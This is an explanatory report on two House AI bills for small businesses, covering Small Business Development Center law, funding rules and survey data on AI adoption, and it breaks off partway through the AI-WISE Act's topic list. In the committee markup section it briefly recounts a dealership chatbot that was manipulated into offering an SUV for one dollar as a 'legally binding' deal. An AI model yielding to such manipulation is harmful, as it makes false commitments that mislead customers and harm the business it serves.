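# The AI for Main Street Act and the House Vote of January 20, 2026

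## The Small Business Administration's advice centers and the law that governs them

On January 20, 2026, the US House of Representatives passed two bills on artificial intelligence (AI) and small business. The AI for Main Street Act (H.R. 5764) would require the country's Small Business Development Centers to give advice on AI. It passed by 395 votes to 14, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. The AI-WISE Act (H.R. 5784), which would require the Small Business Administration to publish teaching material on AI, passed by voice vote. To become law, a bill must also pass the Senate with the same text and then be signed by the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto.

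Both bills would amend the Small Business Act, the 1953 statute that created the Small Business Administration (SBA). The agency guarantees part of the loans that banks make to firms unable to borrow elsewhere on reasonable terms, with a limit of $5 million per loan in its main program. It also lends directly after natural disasters, helps small firms win federal contracts, and pays for business advice. SBA staff once gave that advice themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Administration* (2026), a primer for members of Congress, the agency gradually came to rely more on outside organizations, which it calls resource partners. In fiscal year 2024, its advice and training programs reached about 644,000 business owners, including about 275,800 served by Small Business Development Centers.

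The law defines small businesses broadly. A small business must operate for profit, be independently owned, have a place of business in the United States, and either work mainly there or contribute significantly to the US economy. It must not dominate its industry nationally, and it must stay under a size limit that the SBA sets for each industry. The limit is usually based on number of employees for manufacturers and mines, and on average annual receipts for most other industries. The SBA's main loan program has an alternative size test, under which a firm qualifies with up to $20 million in tangible net worth and up to $6.5 million in average yearly net income after federal tax. The advice centers also serve people who have not yet started a business.

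### How a center works

A Small Business Development Center (SBDC) is a local organization working under an SBA grant. Congress added the program to the Small Business Act in 1980, as section 21. Each year the SBA signs a cooperative agreement, a form of grant in which the agency stays closely involved, with a host organization that runs a network across a state or region. Since the end of 1990, the U.S. Code's *Small business development center program authorization* has required the SBA to choose new hosts from colleges, universities and Women's Business Centers, with an exception for the Northern Mariana Islands. Organizations that already held a grant at that date, such as a state agency, could keep it.

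Texas has four of these networks, California has five, and every other state, the District of Columbia and five territories have one each. The total of 63 matches the Small Business Administration (SBA) grant notice *CY 2025 Small Business Development Center Program*. In each network, a lead center handles the budget, reporting and quality control, and service centers see the clients. The SBA currently counts 63 lead centers and more than 800 locations. The Congressional Research Service gives a higher figure of more than 900 service centers as of fiscal 2024, and one line on the SBA's page still reads "900 800", apparently the old figure next to its replacement.

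A center must have a full-time director and staff. It must also have access to business analysts who counsel clients, specialists in fields such as technology transfer and cybersecurity, and part-time professionals for work the regular staff cannot cover. The statute also requires centers to hire private consultants and engineers. For centers hosted by universities, SBA rules in *Small Business Development Centers*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, set the minimum salary of a lead center's director at roughly a full professor's and that of a service center's director at roughly an assistant professor's.

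Much of the work is one-to-one counseling. An adviser might help an owner write a business plan, apply for a loan or bid on a contract. The adviser may attend the meeting with the bank but may not vouch for the client's creditworthiness or take part in the lending decision. Centers must keep clients' names and contact details private unless the client consents, with narrow exceptions for court orders, audits and surveys.

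The statute forbids a center to charge clients for counseling. The center may charge a reasonable fee for a class, for research, or for an outside consultant it hires for one client. A shop owner can therefore get free advice on whether to add a chatbot to the shop's website, but may have to pay for a workshop on the same subject.

The host must match every dollar of its SBA grant with a dollar from non-federal sources. At least half of the match must be cash, from the university or the state legislature, for example. The rest can be overhead or in-kind contributions such as office space. Client fees and unpaid student labor do not count toward the match. Money from other federal programs does not count either, except for community development grants. Small island territories get relief from part of the requirement.

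The SBA divides the grant money among the states by population, with a minimum grant for the smallest. The minimum is $500,000 when the program has between $81.5 million and $90 million, and above $90 million it rises in proportion to the program's funding. At the $150 million that Congress provided for fiscal 2026, the minimum is about $833,000. No state's grant may exceed its matching funds, so a network that loses local support can also lose federal money, and a larger appropriation helps a network only to the extent that it can match the increase.

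The SBDCs are the largest of several resource partners. Women's Business Centers, of which the SBA counts more than 100, do similar work. They focus on women who own or want to start firms but also serve men, and they too must match their grants. SCORE, a nonprofit originally called the Service Corps of Retired Executives, has more than 9,000 volunteers who mentor business owners for free. The 31 Veterans Business Outreach Centers advise veterans, active service members and their spouses. The SBA also has 68 district offices, whose staff train business owners and work with the partners.

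### The list of duties

Section 21(c)(3) of the Small Business Act lists the services that an SBDC must provide, in subparagraphs (A) through (U). Subparagraph (A) covers one-to-one counseling. Subparagraph (C) covers help with exporting, from finding foreign buyers to arranging finance. Subparagraph (J) requires a center to keep a library of current information and statistics for small firms. Subparagraph (T), which is still in the list, covers help in setting up drug-free workplace programs "on or before October 1, 2006".

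Congress has also given two items on the list the same letter by mistake. In August 2018 it enacted a subparagraph (U) on succession planning, under which centers help owners pass a business on to its employees through a cooperative or an employee trust. In October 2018 it enacted another subparagraph (U), on providing intellectual property training with the US Patent and Trademark Office. Both laws were given the next free letter after (T), and nobody reconciled them. A footnote in the U.S. Code reads "Two subpars. (U) have been enacted." Both duties are in force, so the list has 22 items under 21 letters, and a citation to "section 21(c)(3)(U)" could mean either one. The AI for Main Street Act would relabel the patent-office duty as (V) and add an item on AI as (W).

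An SBA regulation refers to section 21(c)(3) as the full list of "compulsory services", but requires a network to provide counseling, training and specialized services only "to the extent practicable". None of the 22 items on the list sets a minimum number of clients, hours or trained advisers. The pressure on centers to provide these services comes mostly through the cooperative agreement. The SBA negotiates yearly goals with the lead center and with the association that represents the SBDCs, and a network that misses its goals risks suspension or the loss of its grant. The agency can also use the agreement to name subjects for special attention, and its current examples include cybersecurity, employee ownership and intellectual property.

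The list is also a minimum, since services "shall include, but shall not be limited to" the lettered items. The next paragraph of the statute requires centers to keep upgrading their services as the needs of small firms change. Centers can therefore already teach AI, and the network has run an AI training program since 2024. Adding AI training to the list would require centers to offer it.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for more detailed requirements. In 2016 Congress required every center to have access to cybersecurity specialists. In 2022 it told the SBA to set up or designate a program to certify SBDC employees in cyber planning. A lead center that takes part must have at least five certified employees, or 10 percent of its staff if that is fewer. If Congress appropriates the money, the SBA may reimburse lead centers for the cost of certification, up to a combined $350,000 a year,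 or an average of about $5,600 for each of the 63 lead centers. That is a small sum, but the cyber provision does set a staffing minimum and authorize funding to meet it, which the general list in section 21(c)(3) does not.

### How Congress creates a duty without money

Congress normally deals with a program and its funding in separate laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* defines an authorization as a provision that sets out what the government has authority to do. It can create a program or change its rules, and it can also set the amount that Congress may later provide. An appropriation lets an agency commit money and draw it from the Treasury. An authorization does not fund anything on its own, as the Service's *Spending on Unauthorized Programs* states explicitly.

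The last dollar amounts that Congress authorized for the SBDC program's main grants were $130 million for fiscal 2005 and $135 million for fiscal 2006. Section 21 sets no amount for any later year, but Congress has continued to fund the centers.

When Congress gives an agency a duty but appropriates too little to carry it out, the duty remains law even though the agency may be unable to fulfill it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* (2016). An SBDC's position is somewhat different because its host accepts the duties as conditions of a grant and can decline to renew it. But a host that wants to keep the grant must accept all the duties, including any that Congress has added without increasing the grant.

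The House adds such items in a standard way. The *AI for Main Street Act* ends with a section headed "Compliance with CUTGO", which provides that "No additional amounts are authorized to carry out this Act". The AI-WISE Act has an equivalent clause. CUTGO is short for "cut as you go", and the House uses the name for two different things.

One is a formal rule, clause 10 of House Rule XXI, which the House adopted in 2011 and again in 2023, according to the Congressional Institute. It requires any bill that raises mandatory spending, which does not need a yearly appropriation, to cut other mandatory spending by at least as much. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XXI, Clause 10* states that the rule does not cover discretionary spending. It therefore does not apply to SBDC grants, which Congress decides on each year in appropriations bills.

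The other, a practice of the Republican leadership, is the one that explains the clause. The House Majority Leader's *119th Congress Floor Protocols*, the guidelines by which the leadership schedules bills, require a bill that authorizes money for a new program, or more money for an existing one, to cut the authorization of a current program by the same amount. A bill can comply without a cut if it directs an agency to do something that the agency's regular administrative budget can reasonably support and provides no specific authorization of funds, or if it widens the permitted uses of existing money without requiring more. The Republican conference has similar limits on new programs and higher spending for bills that come up under suspension of the rules, the fast procedure that the House used for both AI bills.

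The exception for regular budgets suits the AI-WISE Act better than the AI for Main Street Act. Under the AI-WISE Act, the SBA's own staff would publish teaching material. The AI for Main Street Act would instead rely on employees of universities and other hosts to advise individual firms on AI. Their work is funded by grants that their networks must match locally, and whether those grants can "reasonably" cover another subject depends on how much spare capacity the centers have.

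The clause leaves the centers' existing funding in place, and Congress can still appropriate more in a later year. Until it does, a center that takes on a new subject has to pay for it from its current grant and match, or find more money locally or from sponsors. The center could charge for workshops, but one-to-one advice would still have to be free.

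## How many small businesses use AI, 2023 to 2026

The sponsors of both House bills argued that small firms are falling behind large ones in their use of AI. Large firms do report more use in surveys by the Census Bureau, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and the National Federation of Independent Business. The size of the gap is harder to determine, partly because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025, after the sponsors drafted their bills and before the House voted.

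### What was known in the fall of 2025

The main data series comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Bureau sends questions to about 200,000 businesses out of a sample of 1.2 million, so it surveys each business once every 12 weeks. The sample includes only nonfarm businesses with employees, which excludes people who work alone, though they can also be clients of an SBDC. Only around 10 percent of businesses responded in the winter of 2025–26, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), but that still meant about 117,000 businesses.

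From September 2023 the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in fall 2023 to 9.7 percent in early August 2025, figures that the AI company Anthropic cited in its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). The question was narrow enough that a roofer who drafted emails with a chatbot could reasonably have answered no.

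Under that wording, AI use was highest among firms with 250 or more employees and firms with one to four, and lower among firms of sizes in between, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note.

In September 2025 the SBA's Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms' interests within the federal government, announced that small firms were "closing the gap" with large firms in AI use. The announcement, *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025), counted every firm with fewer than 250 employees as small. It put their rate of AI use at 8.8 percent, up from 6.3 percent six months earlier, and estimated that they were about a year behind large firms. The rate for large firms was 11.1 percent six months earlier, but the announcement gave no current figure for them, so it doesn't show how far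 the gap had closed. The gap may also have narrowed partly because AI use fell among large firms. That month the investment firm Apollo published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", which the programmer Willison later updated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

The gap between size groups had grown over a longer period. Willison's version of the chart shows AI use between 3 and 5 percent in every size group in late 2023, and between 7 and 13 percent by September 2025, with the largest firms at the top.

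The sponsors could also draw on two surveys by business associations, which gave very different results. The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB) asked owners, "Do you currently use any AI technologies for any business activities", and its examples included ChatGPT, Copilot and Canva. In NFIB's *Small Business and Technology* (2025), 24 percent of 514 small employers said yes. The share was 21 percent for firms with one to nine employees and 48 percent for those with 50 or more. Only 31 firms had 50 or more employees, so the 48 percent figure could easily be off by 15 points in either direction.

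The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported far more use. It surveyed 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees in June 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). In its *2025 Empowering Small Business Report* (2025), 58 percent of firms said they used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, up from 40 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2023.

### The reworded question and the 2026 figures

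In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions". The reported rate went from about 10 percent under the old wording to about 18 percent at the end of the year. The old series had risen by only about 4 points in the year to September, so most of the jump must come from the new wording, and the two series can't be joined into one trend. In manufacturing the rate rose by 159 percent, by Allen's calculation, presumably because many factories use AI in the office but not on the production line.

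Responses to the broader question also showed a wider gap in AI use between small and large firms. Firms with one to four employees, which had earlier stood out, now reported about as much use as other firms with fewer than 20 and clearly less than larger ones. By early May 2026 the rate was 37 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 32 percent for those with 100 to 249, but under 20 percent for those with four or fewer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The gap widened between December and May, the period when the House passed the bills and sent them to the Senate, because use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones.

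AI use among small firms has since started to rise. The rate for all businesses rose from 19.8 percent in early May to 24.6 percent in the survey that ended on October 4, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a set of charts of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Firms with 50 or more employees are about 5 percent of all firms, so they could not have produced a rise of nearly 5 points by themselves.

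Large firms are still well ahead. Willison charted the Census release of October 22, 2026, averaging six surveys to smooth out noise, and got 40.7 percent for firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5 percent for 100 to 249, 27.9 percent for 50 to 99 and 23.8 percent for 20 to 49. In *AI adoption by firm size*, Poleg found a rate of roughly one-fifth for the smallest firms in August. A large employer is about twice as likely as a very small one to report using AI. The sponsors' premise fits the 2026 figures better than the figures they had when they wrote the bills.

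Part of this gap is arithmetic, though, because a large firm has more people and departments that might give it a reason to answer yes. If each worker in the country had a 5 percent chance of using AI, whatever the size of the employer, about 19 percent of four-person firms would have at least one user, and so would practically every firm with 250 people. The real rate for large firms is much lower than that, perhaps because the person filling in the form overlooks scattered use or doesn't count it. But the example shows how a gap could appear even if workers at small firms used AI just as much as those at large ones. Allen makes a similar point and concludes that we can't tell from adoption rates alone whether AI favors large firms or helps small ones compete.

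AI use varies about as much by industry as by firm size. In May 2026, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector (which includes publishing, software and telecoms) reported using AI, compared with around 14 percent of retailers. The rate for hotels and restaurants was 8 percent at the end of 2025.

### Why estimates for the same year differ

Two more surveys from late 2025 gave higher numbers than the Census Bureau's. The 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks run a yearly Small Business Credit Survey of firms with fewer than 500 employees. In their *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), 46 percent of firms with employees used AI. The estimate from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which goes to executives, was that 78 percent of the workforce was employed at firms that use AI. That figure weights firms by size, so one firm with 1,000 employees counts as much as 100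 firms with 10 employees each.

| Survey and date | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, old question, August 2025 | Employers of all sizes | AI in producing goods or services, last two weeks | 9.7% |
| Census, new question, November 2025 to January 2026 | Employers of all sizes | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 18% |
| NFIB, 2025 | 514 small employers | Any AI technology for any business activity | 24% |
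| Federal Reserve Banks, September to November 2025 | 5,248 employers with up to 499 staff | AI used for work by the business or any employee | 46% |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, June 2025 | 3,870 firms with under 250 staff | Generative AI, as reported by the firm | 58% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | 1,032 executives | Any of seven types of AI, including robotics; weighted by employment | 78% |

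Census Bureau data can account for a good part of this spread. The Bureau added extra questions on AI to its survey in the winter of 2025–26, and the working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function. The survey's old question had produced less than 10 percent only a few months earlier. When the Bureau asked instead whether workers used AI in their tasks, the share rose to 23 percent, since some employees use a chatbot even though their firm hasn't adopted AI. Weighting that answer by employment brings it to 41 percent.

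AI use was 23 percent in the Census survey and 46 percent in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey. Both surveys cover firms with employees, count each firm equally, and include use by individual workers. But the Reserve Banks did not limit use to a two-week period, and their definition of AI included "features of software you already use". They also recruited respondents through business-support organizations and email lists rather than by random sampling, and respondents chose whether to answer the AI questions at the end. The Banks weighted the answers to match the country's small firms by size, age, industry, location and type of owner, but weighting can't correct for a greater interest in AI among those who took part. Among the firms using AI, 37 percent described it as not important to producing their core goods or services.

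The definition of AI can affect adoption estimates even more than the sample does. In its 2024 survey, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce found that 98 percent of small businesses used a tool "enabled by AI" and 40 percent used generative AI. The bank JPMorganChase uses payment records covering 4.6 million small firms and counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service. This measure includes firms that have since stopped using AI but omits those that use only free tools.

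The Chamber's charitable foundation and the polling company Ipsos found in June 2026 that half of workers at small businesses use AI at work, as reported in Trade and Industry Development's *Study* (2026). Because the survey measured use by workers rather than firms, this doesn't mean that half of small businesses use AI.

The Census series is the best source for the share of US employers that use AI, as Allen also concludes. It has the broadest sample, and the Census Bureau repeats the question every two weeks. It may undercount casual use, and about 10 percent of respondents in late 2025 did not know whether their firm used AI.

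### The 59 percent figure for Montana

During the House debate on the AI-WISE Act, Representative Troy Downing of Montana, a co-lead of the bill, cited a 2025 Chamber report and said that 59 percent of Montana's small businesses "have adopted AI into their operations". He said this "pales in comparison" to near-universal adoption among Fortune 500 companies (Congressional Record, 2026).

The number is correct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists 59 percent as the share of Montana small businesses that "currently use an AI platform". "Adopted into their operations" is a stronger description, and the same entry lists only 35 percent as using generative AI chatbots. The estimate is also rough. If the Chamber spread its 3,870 responses evenly over the 50 states and the District of Columbia, about 76 came from Montana, giving a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Results for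 other states run from 31 percent in West Virginia to 77 percent in Maine, and small samples probably explain some of that range.

The comparison with the Fortune 500 is weaker. Downing named no source for his claim about large companies, and a fair comparison would ask both groups the same question. The Census Bureau does that, but its top group starts at 250 employees and so includes thousands of companies far smaller than the Fortune 500. Even in October 2026, about 41 percent of that group used AI, well below the Chamber's figure for small firms in Montana.

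The Chamber itself had used the survey to argue that small firms were already embracing AI and that a patchwork of state AI laws could hold them back (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes how it brought business owners to Congress in October 2026 to ask for a single national framework, citing the next edition of the survey. The Chamber therefore has an interest in showing that AI is widespread and useful. This doesn't make its numbers wrong, but they are the highest of the surveys limited to small firms, and they are widely cited. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Moran Reintroduce Bill to Help Small Business Leverage AI Tools* (2026), a press release for a related bill, repeats the 58 percent figure.

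NFIB also lobbies for small firms, and in its report it asks whether there are ways to "ease the adoption lag", but its estimate is less than half the Chamber's.

### What owners say holds them back

In the Federal Reserve Banks' 2025 survey, a third of firms with employees neither used AI nor planned to. The most common reason, given by 56 percent of these firms, was that AI did not apply to their business. Another 30 percent preferred not to use it. Fewer named an obstacle that training might remove: 19 percent had trouble finding the right tool, 13 percent found AI too difficult or confusing, and 12 percent lacked the time. Most of the other answers were about data security (18 percent), accuracy (17 percent), ethical or social concerns (16 percent) and cost (13 percent). Firms could choose several answers.

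Nearly one in five employers considers AI irrelevant to its work. Some are surely right, but others may not know what the tools can do, and the survey doesn't distinguish between the two groups. NFIB's results suggest the second group is not small, since 42 percent of the employers it surveyed were not at all familiar with AI technologies for business. Three-quarters of those not using AI had no plans to start within a year.

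Firms that already want AI report problems closer to those an adviser could help with. Among firms planning to adopt it within 12 months, 54 percent told the Reserve Banks they had trouble finding tools or adapting them to their needs, 37 percent cited the time needed to implement AI or train employees, and 32 percent cited cost. Current users most often cited accuracy, at 46 percent, followed by finding and adapting tools, at 43 percent. About a quarter of each group reported no challenges.

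Owners described these concerns in their own words in an earlier round of the same survey, from fall 2024, which included the open-ended question "Is your business currently using or planning to use Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) reports that more than 8,500 firms responded, including some with no employees, and that nearly 40 percent were using AI or planning to. Some owners in health care wanted AI but could not afford a version that met federal privacy rules. A psychotherapist considered it unethical to use AI for the practice's work. Others complained that their bookkeeping software had added AI features they could not turn off.

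Many owners also said that AI cost too much, even though many tools have free versions. Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues could not tell whether these owners had tried the free versions and found them inadequate or had never heard of them. An adviser could find out which in one meeting. Owners often learn about new technology from the people selling it. In the NFIB survey, 28 percent of owners who had recently adopted new technology got the idea from a vendor, compared with 13 percent who got it from another business owner.

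## The AI for Main Street Act, October to December 2025

Representative Mark Alford, a Missouri Republican, introduced H.R. 5764 with Hillary Scholten, a Michigan Democrat, on October 17, 2025. Both sit on the House Committee on Small Business, which handles bills about the SBA. In a statement quoted in AfroTech's *House of Representatives Approves AI for Main Street Act*, Alford argued that big businesses have the money and staff to invest in AI while "Main Street is being left behind." His three-page draft would add one item to the list of services that SBDCs must provide and a definition of AI to the Small Business Act.

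### The committee's vote and amendment

The committee took up the bill on November 18 at a markup, a meeting to amend bills and decide whether to send them to the full House. Four members spoke, all in favor, according to the House Committee on Small Business transcript, *Markup of H.R. 5763, Main Street Parity Act* (2026). Alford said the bill builds on existing efforts such as AI U, the training program that the SBDC network launched with Google. Scholten said owners need a trusted local place to turn to, and that AI help from centers had been a "game-changer" in her district. The chairman, Roger Williams of Texas, said small firms were struggling to keep up because of limited resources, lack of training and worries about cybersecurity.

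Nydia Velázquez of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke more about the risks. She described a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, that put a customer service chatbot on its website. Someone manipulated the chatbot into offering a Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar and calling the deal legally binding.

None of the four discussed what the new duty would cost the centers, or how many of their advisers know enough about AI to carry it out. Some of their descriptions also went beyond the bill's text. Scholten spoke of "equipping these centers with AI-focused training", but the bill does not provide for training the centers' staff. Williams said centers would provide "ongoing support", which the bill does not require. Velázquez said the bill "would allow" centers to help owners evaluate AI, though they can already do that.

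All 27 members of the committee voted for the bill, as they did for five of the other six bills they considered that day. They approved the remaining bill, which would make permanent an SBA hotline for complaints about regulations, by 18-9.

Before the vote, the committee adopted Alford's "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which replaces the whole text of a bill. The version the U.S. House of Representatives printed in December therefore shows everything after the opening formula as struck out and rewritten. A line-by-line comparison with the introduced bill, the House of Representatives' *AI for Mainstreet Act* (2025), shows that the substitute only corrected "Mainstreet" in the title to "Main Street". Alford's draft of October 7 has the same provisions, so the wording of the new duty did not change between that draft and the House vote in January. The old spelling survives in some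 places, including the bill tracker of the American Institute of Physics, AIP's *AI for Mainstreet Act of 2025*.

The committee sent the bill to the House on December 12 with a report, H. Rept. 119-403. By then, Democrats Vindman, Harder and Cisneros had joined Scholten as cosponsors. None of the four was a Republican, although all 15 Republicans on the committee had voted for the bill.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes the budget for Congress, must by law estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves (CBO, 2026). As of March 5, 2026, more than six weeks after the House vote, CBO's list of published estimates included none for H.R. 5764, though it included one for H.R. 5788, a loan oversight bill from the same markup. CBO also reviews bills before the House considers them under suspension of the rules, but *Legislation considered under suspension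 of the Rules of the House of Representatives* (CBO, 2026) describes that review as covering mandatory spending and revenues. Congress funds SBDC grants through yearly appropriations, so such a review would not normally estimate the cost of the extra work for centers.

### What centers would have to do

The new item, subparagraph (W), would require centers to assist small firms "in evaluating artificial intelligence concerning operations". This would have to include outreach, as well as information, guidance and training on three subjects:

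- best practices for using AI
- using AI for five purposes: preparing for the unexpected, protecting data and intellectual property, strengthening cybersecurity, complying with regulations and earning customers' trust
- incorporating AI into business operations

Helping a firm "evaluate" AI presumably means helping it judge whether AI would be useful in its work. An adviser who concludes that a two-person upholstery shop doesn't need a chatbot has still helped the owner evaluate AI. Such advice could be valuable to the many owners who told the Federal Reserve Banks that AI did not apply to their business.

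The three subjects lean more toward adoption. They cover how to use AI, but not when to avoid it, how to compare products or what they cost. Alford told the committee that centers would help firms "evaluate and adopt" AI. The word "adopt" isn't in the bill, but "incorporating" comes close. The bill introduces the list with "including", so a center could also cover the missing subjects.

The bill does not define "best practices" or name anyone to decide what they are. A center could take them from a federal agency, a trade association or a software company.

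The second subject, with its five uses, covers AI as a tool for solving problems that AI can also cause. A firm can use AI to protect data, for example with software that flags suspicious logins. But many owners would instead ask whether customer records are safe when an employee pastes them into a chatbot. A restaurant could ask a chatbot which labeling rules apply to its bottled sauces, but the owner would still be responsible if the answer were wrong. The Watsonville chatbot is an example of how AI could weaken customer trust instead of improving it. Centers could deal with these risks under "best practices", but the bill doesn't specifically require them to.

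The five uses also leave out much of what small firms are likely to want. Scholten's own examples at the markup were bookkeeping, inventory and reaching customers, none of which is among the five. They would therefore have to come under the third subject, incorporating AI into operations.

Centers would have to conduct outreach only "to the extent practical", so a center whose staff are already fully booked could do very little of it. The bill does not limit information, guidance and training in this way, although the SBA's regulations already require counseling and training only as far as practicable. Outreach may be what the least informed owners need most, because owners who know nothing about AI, of whom the NFIB survey found many, are unlikely to make an appointment to discuss it.

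The bill ends with the CUTGO clause, so centers would have to absorb the cost of all this themselves.

### Which software counts as AI

The bill would apply the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (15 U.S.C. 9401) throughout the Small Business Act. Under the 2020 law, AI is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for a given set of objectives defined by humans. Under the law, these systems also use input from machines and people to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

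Congress wrote this definition almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, and it does not mention generating text or images. Chatbots still appear to fit it, because they predict which words should come next and offer information in response to a person's request.

The definition could also cover many products that owners may not think of as AI:

- an email filter that predicts which messages are spam
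- a card processor's system for spotting fraud
- checkout software that forecasts sales and recommends when to reorder stock
- a navigation app that chooses a delivery route using predicted traffic
- an advertising platform that decides which users see a shop's ad

A payroll program that only applies fixed tax tables probably falls outside the definition because it does not build a model from data. A spreadsheet that extends a trend line into next month is harder to classify.

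This broad definition lets centers recommend simple tools that suit a firm. It also makes the duty easy to meet, since nearly all small businesses already used some AI-enabled tool in 2024, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. A center could count a class on sales forecasting as AI training without discussing chatbots.

### What the bill leaves out

H.R. 5764 sets no deadline or separate effective date, so the duty would begin as soon as the bill became law. But centers might not feel much pressure until the SBA next negotiated its yearly agreement and goals with their network.

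H.R. 5764 also includes no curriculum and, unlike the cybersecurity provision of 2022, sets no standard for advisers, so someone with almost no training in AI could advise businesses under it.

The bill also would not require centers to report separately on their AI work, or to track how many owners they advise on AI, whether those owners go on to use it, or whether it saves them time or money. Without this information, Congress would have trouble distinguishing a center that runs a weekly AI clinic from one that has only posted a leaflet on its website.

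Finally, the bill has no rule against favoring particular vendors, whereas the AI-WISE Act has one for the SBA's teaching material. The omission matters because companies that sell AI have an interest in teaching people to use it, and Alford presented the bill as building on a program launched with Google. An adviser who learned AI on one company's products might recommend them simply because they are familiar.

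There are reasons to keep the text short. AI tools change so fast that a curriculum written into law in 2025 would soon be out of date, and centers in different places have different clients. More reporting would also take staff time that the bill does not fund. These are good arguments against a detailed curriculum but weaker ones against measuring results, because the SBA could survey a sample of clients a few months after their meetings. The survey would take little of the centers' time and would show whether the advice had been useful.

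### What would change for one business owner

Suppose a bakery owner with six employees wants to know whether AI could answer questions about catering orders. She can get free one-to-one counseling at her local SBDC.

If the center already has an adviser who knows about AI, the bill would not change the meeting. The adviser could look at the bakery's messages, discuss which need a person to answer, and help her test a tool before customers see it. Centers can do this under current law, and Scholten told the committee that centers in her district already offer help with AI.

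The bill would make more difference at a center that does not offer help with AI. Today the staff could tell the owner that they don't cover it. Under H.R. 5764 the center would have to give her some help, but the bill does not specify how much or how soon. She might get a long meeting with a specialist or a link to an online class. If she got nothing, she could complain to the SBA, which can press the network through its yearly agreement.

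In either case she would go to the same center as before, because the bill would not create new training centers. The trade publication MeriTalk correctly reported that help would come through the SBA's existing centers. eWeek's *House Passes Historic AI Bill for US Small Businesses* (2026) overstated the January vote by describing it as "creating a U.S. government mandate" for access to AI education, which a House vote alone cannot do.

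The bill could matter more in later years. A center that now teaches AI by choice can stop if a sponsor leaves or its budget shrinks. If AI were on the statutory list, the center would have to keep offering some help with it, even if that left less time for loan applications and business plans.

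## The AI-WISE Act, October to December 2025

The AI for Main Street Act would require centers to teach AI but would not supply any teaching material. The AI-WISE Act (H.R. 5784) would have the SBA publish some online, where any business owner could use it. Its duties fall on the SBA Administrator. Centers could use the material or add to it but would not have to.

Scholten introduced the bill on October 17, 2025, the same day Alford introduced his, with Downing as the Republican co-lead. AI-WISE stands for "Artificial Intelligence Wisdom for Innovative Small Enterprises". By December 12, the Republican Brian Fitzpatrick and the Democrats Gottheimer, Cisneros, Goodlander and Amo had joined them.

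The Committee on Small Business approved the bill 27-0 at its November 18 markup and sent it to the House on December 12 with a report, H. Rept. 119-405. Nobody offered an amendment. The *Artificial Intelligence Wisdom for Innovative Small Enterprises Act* that the House passed in January has the same provisions as the bill Scholten introduced.

At the markup, Scholten cited a Census Bureau finding that nearly one in four businesses did not know whether they would use AI in production within six months. She called this "untenable", according to the House Committee on Small Business transcript. The figure is weak evidence that owners need teaching material, because an owner who understands AI well may still not know whether the firm will use it within six months. NFIB found a lack of familiarity with AI among small employers, which is better evidence for the bill.

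### Where the bill came from

Velázquez told the committee that she had worked on the bill for two years with Scholten, Downing and outside groups. Downing only joined the House in January 2025, so others must have done the early work. H.R. 5784 appears to be the first version introduced.

In December 2023, Velázquez, Scholten and six other House Small Business Committee Democrats (2023) wrote to the White House budget director and the Commerce Secretary about MyCity, a chatbot that New York City had launched to answer business owners' questions. They asked for guidance on how many errors would be acceptable in an official chatbot, which questions a person should answer instead, and what agencies could do for an owner who received bad advice. The letter was about government chatbots and did not propose training for owners, but the AI-WISE Act covers some of the same problems, including the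 limits of AI models and the need to keep people involved in decisions.

In 2024 other members of Congress proposed giving similar work to other agencies. Senators Maria Cantwell and Jerry Moran wanted the Commerce Department to work with the SBA to create AI training for small firms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Moran Introduce Bill to Help Small Business Leverage AI Tools* (2024). The House Science Committee's *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a House bill, H.R. 9197, that would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance for small firms. NIST is the Commerce Department's standards agency and publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. Under the AI-WISE Act, the SBA would write the material, with advice from NIST.

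### What the SBA would have to publish

The Administrator would have 180 days after the bill became law to put "educational resources and modules" on a learning platform that the SBA already runs. The material would have to be practical and easy for small firms to understand, but the bill does not set its length or format or name the platform. The SBA would also have to maintain the material and work with its resource partners to tell owners about it.

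The material must cover ten topics "to the extent practicable". They fall into four groups:

- **How AI works:** how models work and how their limits affect the results, how to tell whether software used AI to produce something, and how to keep up with the technology
- **Dealing with suppliers:** how to understand the terms of use and follow changes to them, and how to work with companies that provide AI tools
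- **Avoiding harm:** how to manage risks, keep what users type private, and keep people involved in important decisions
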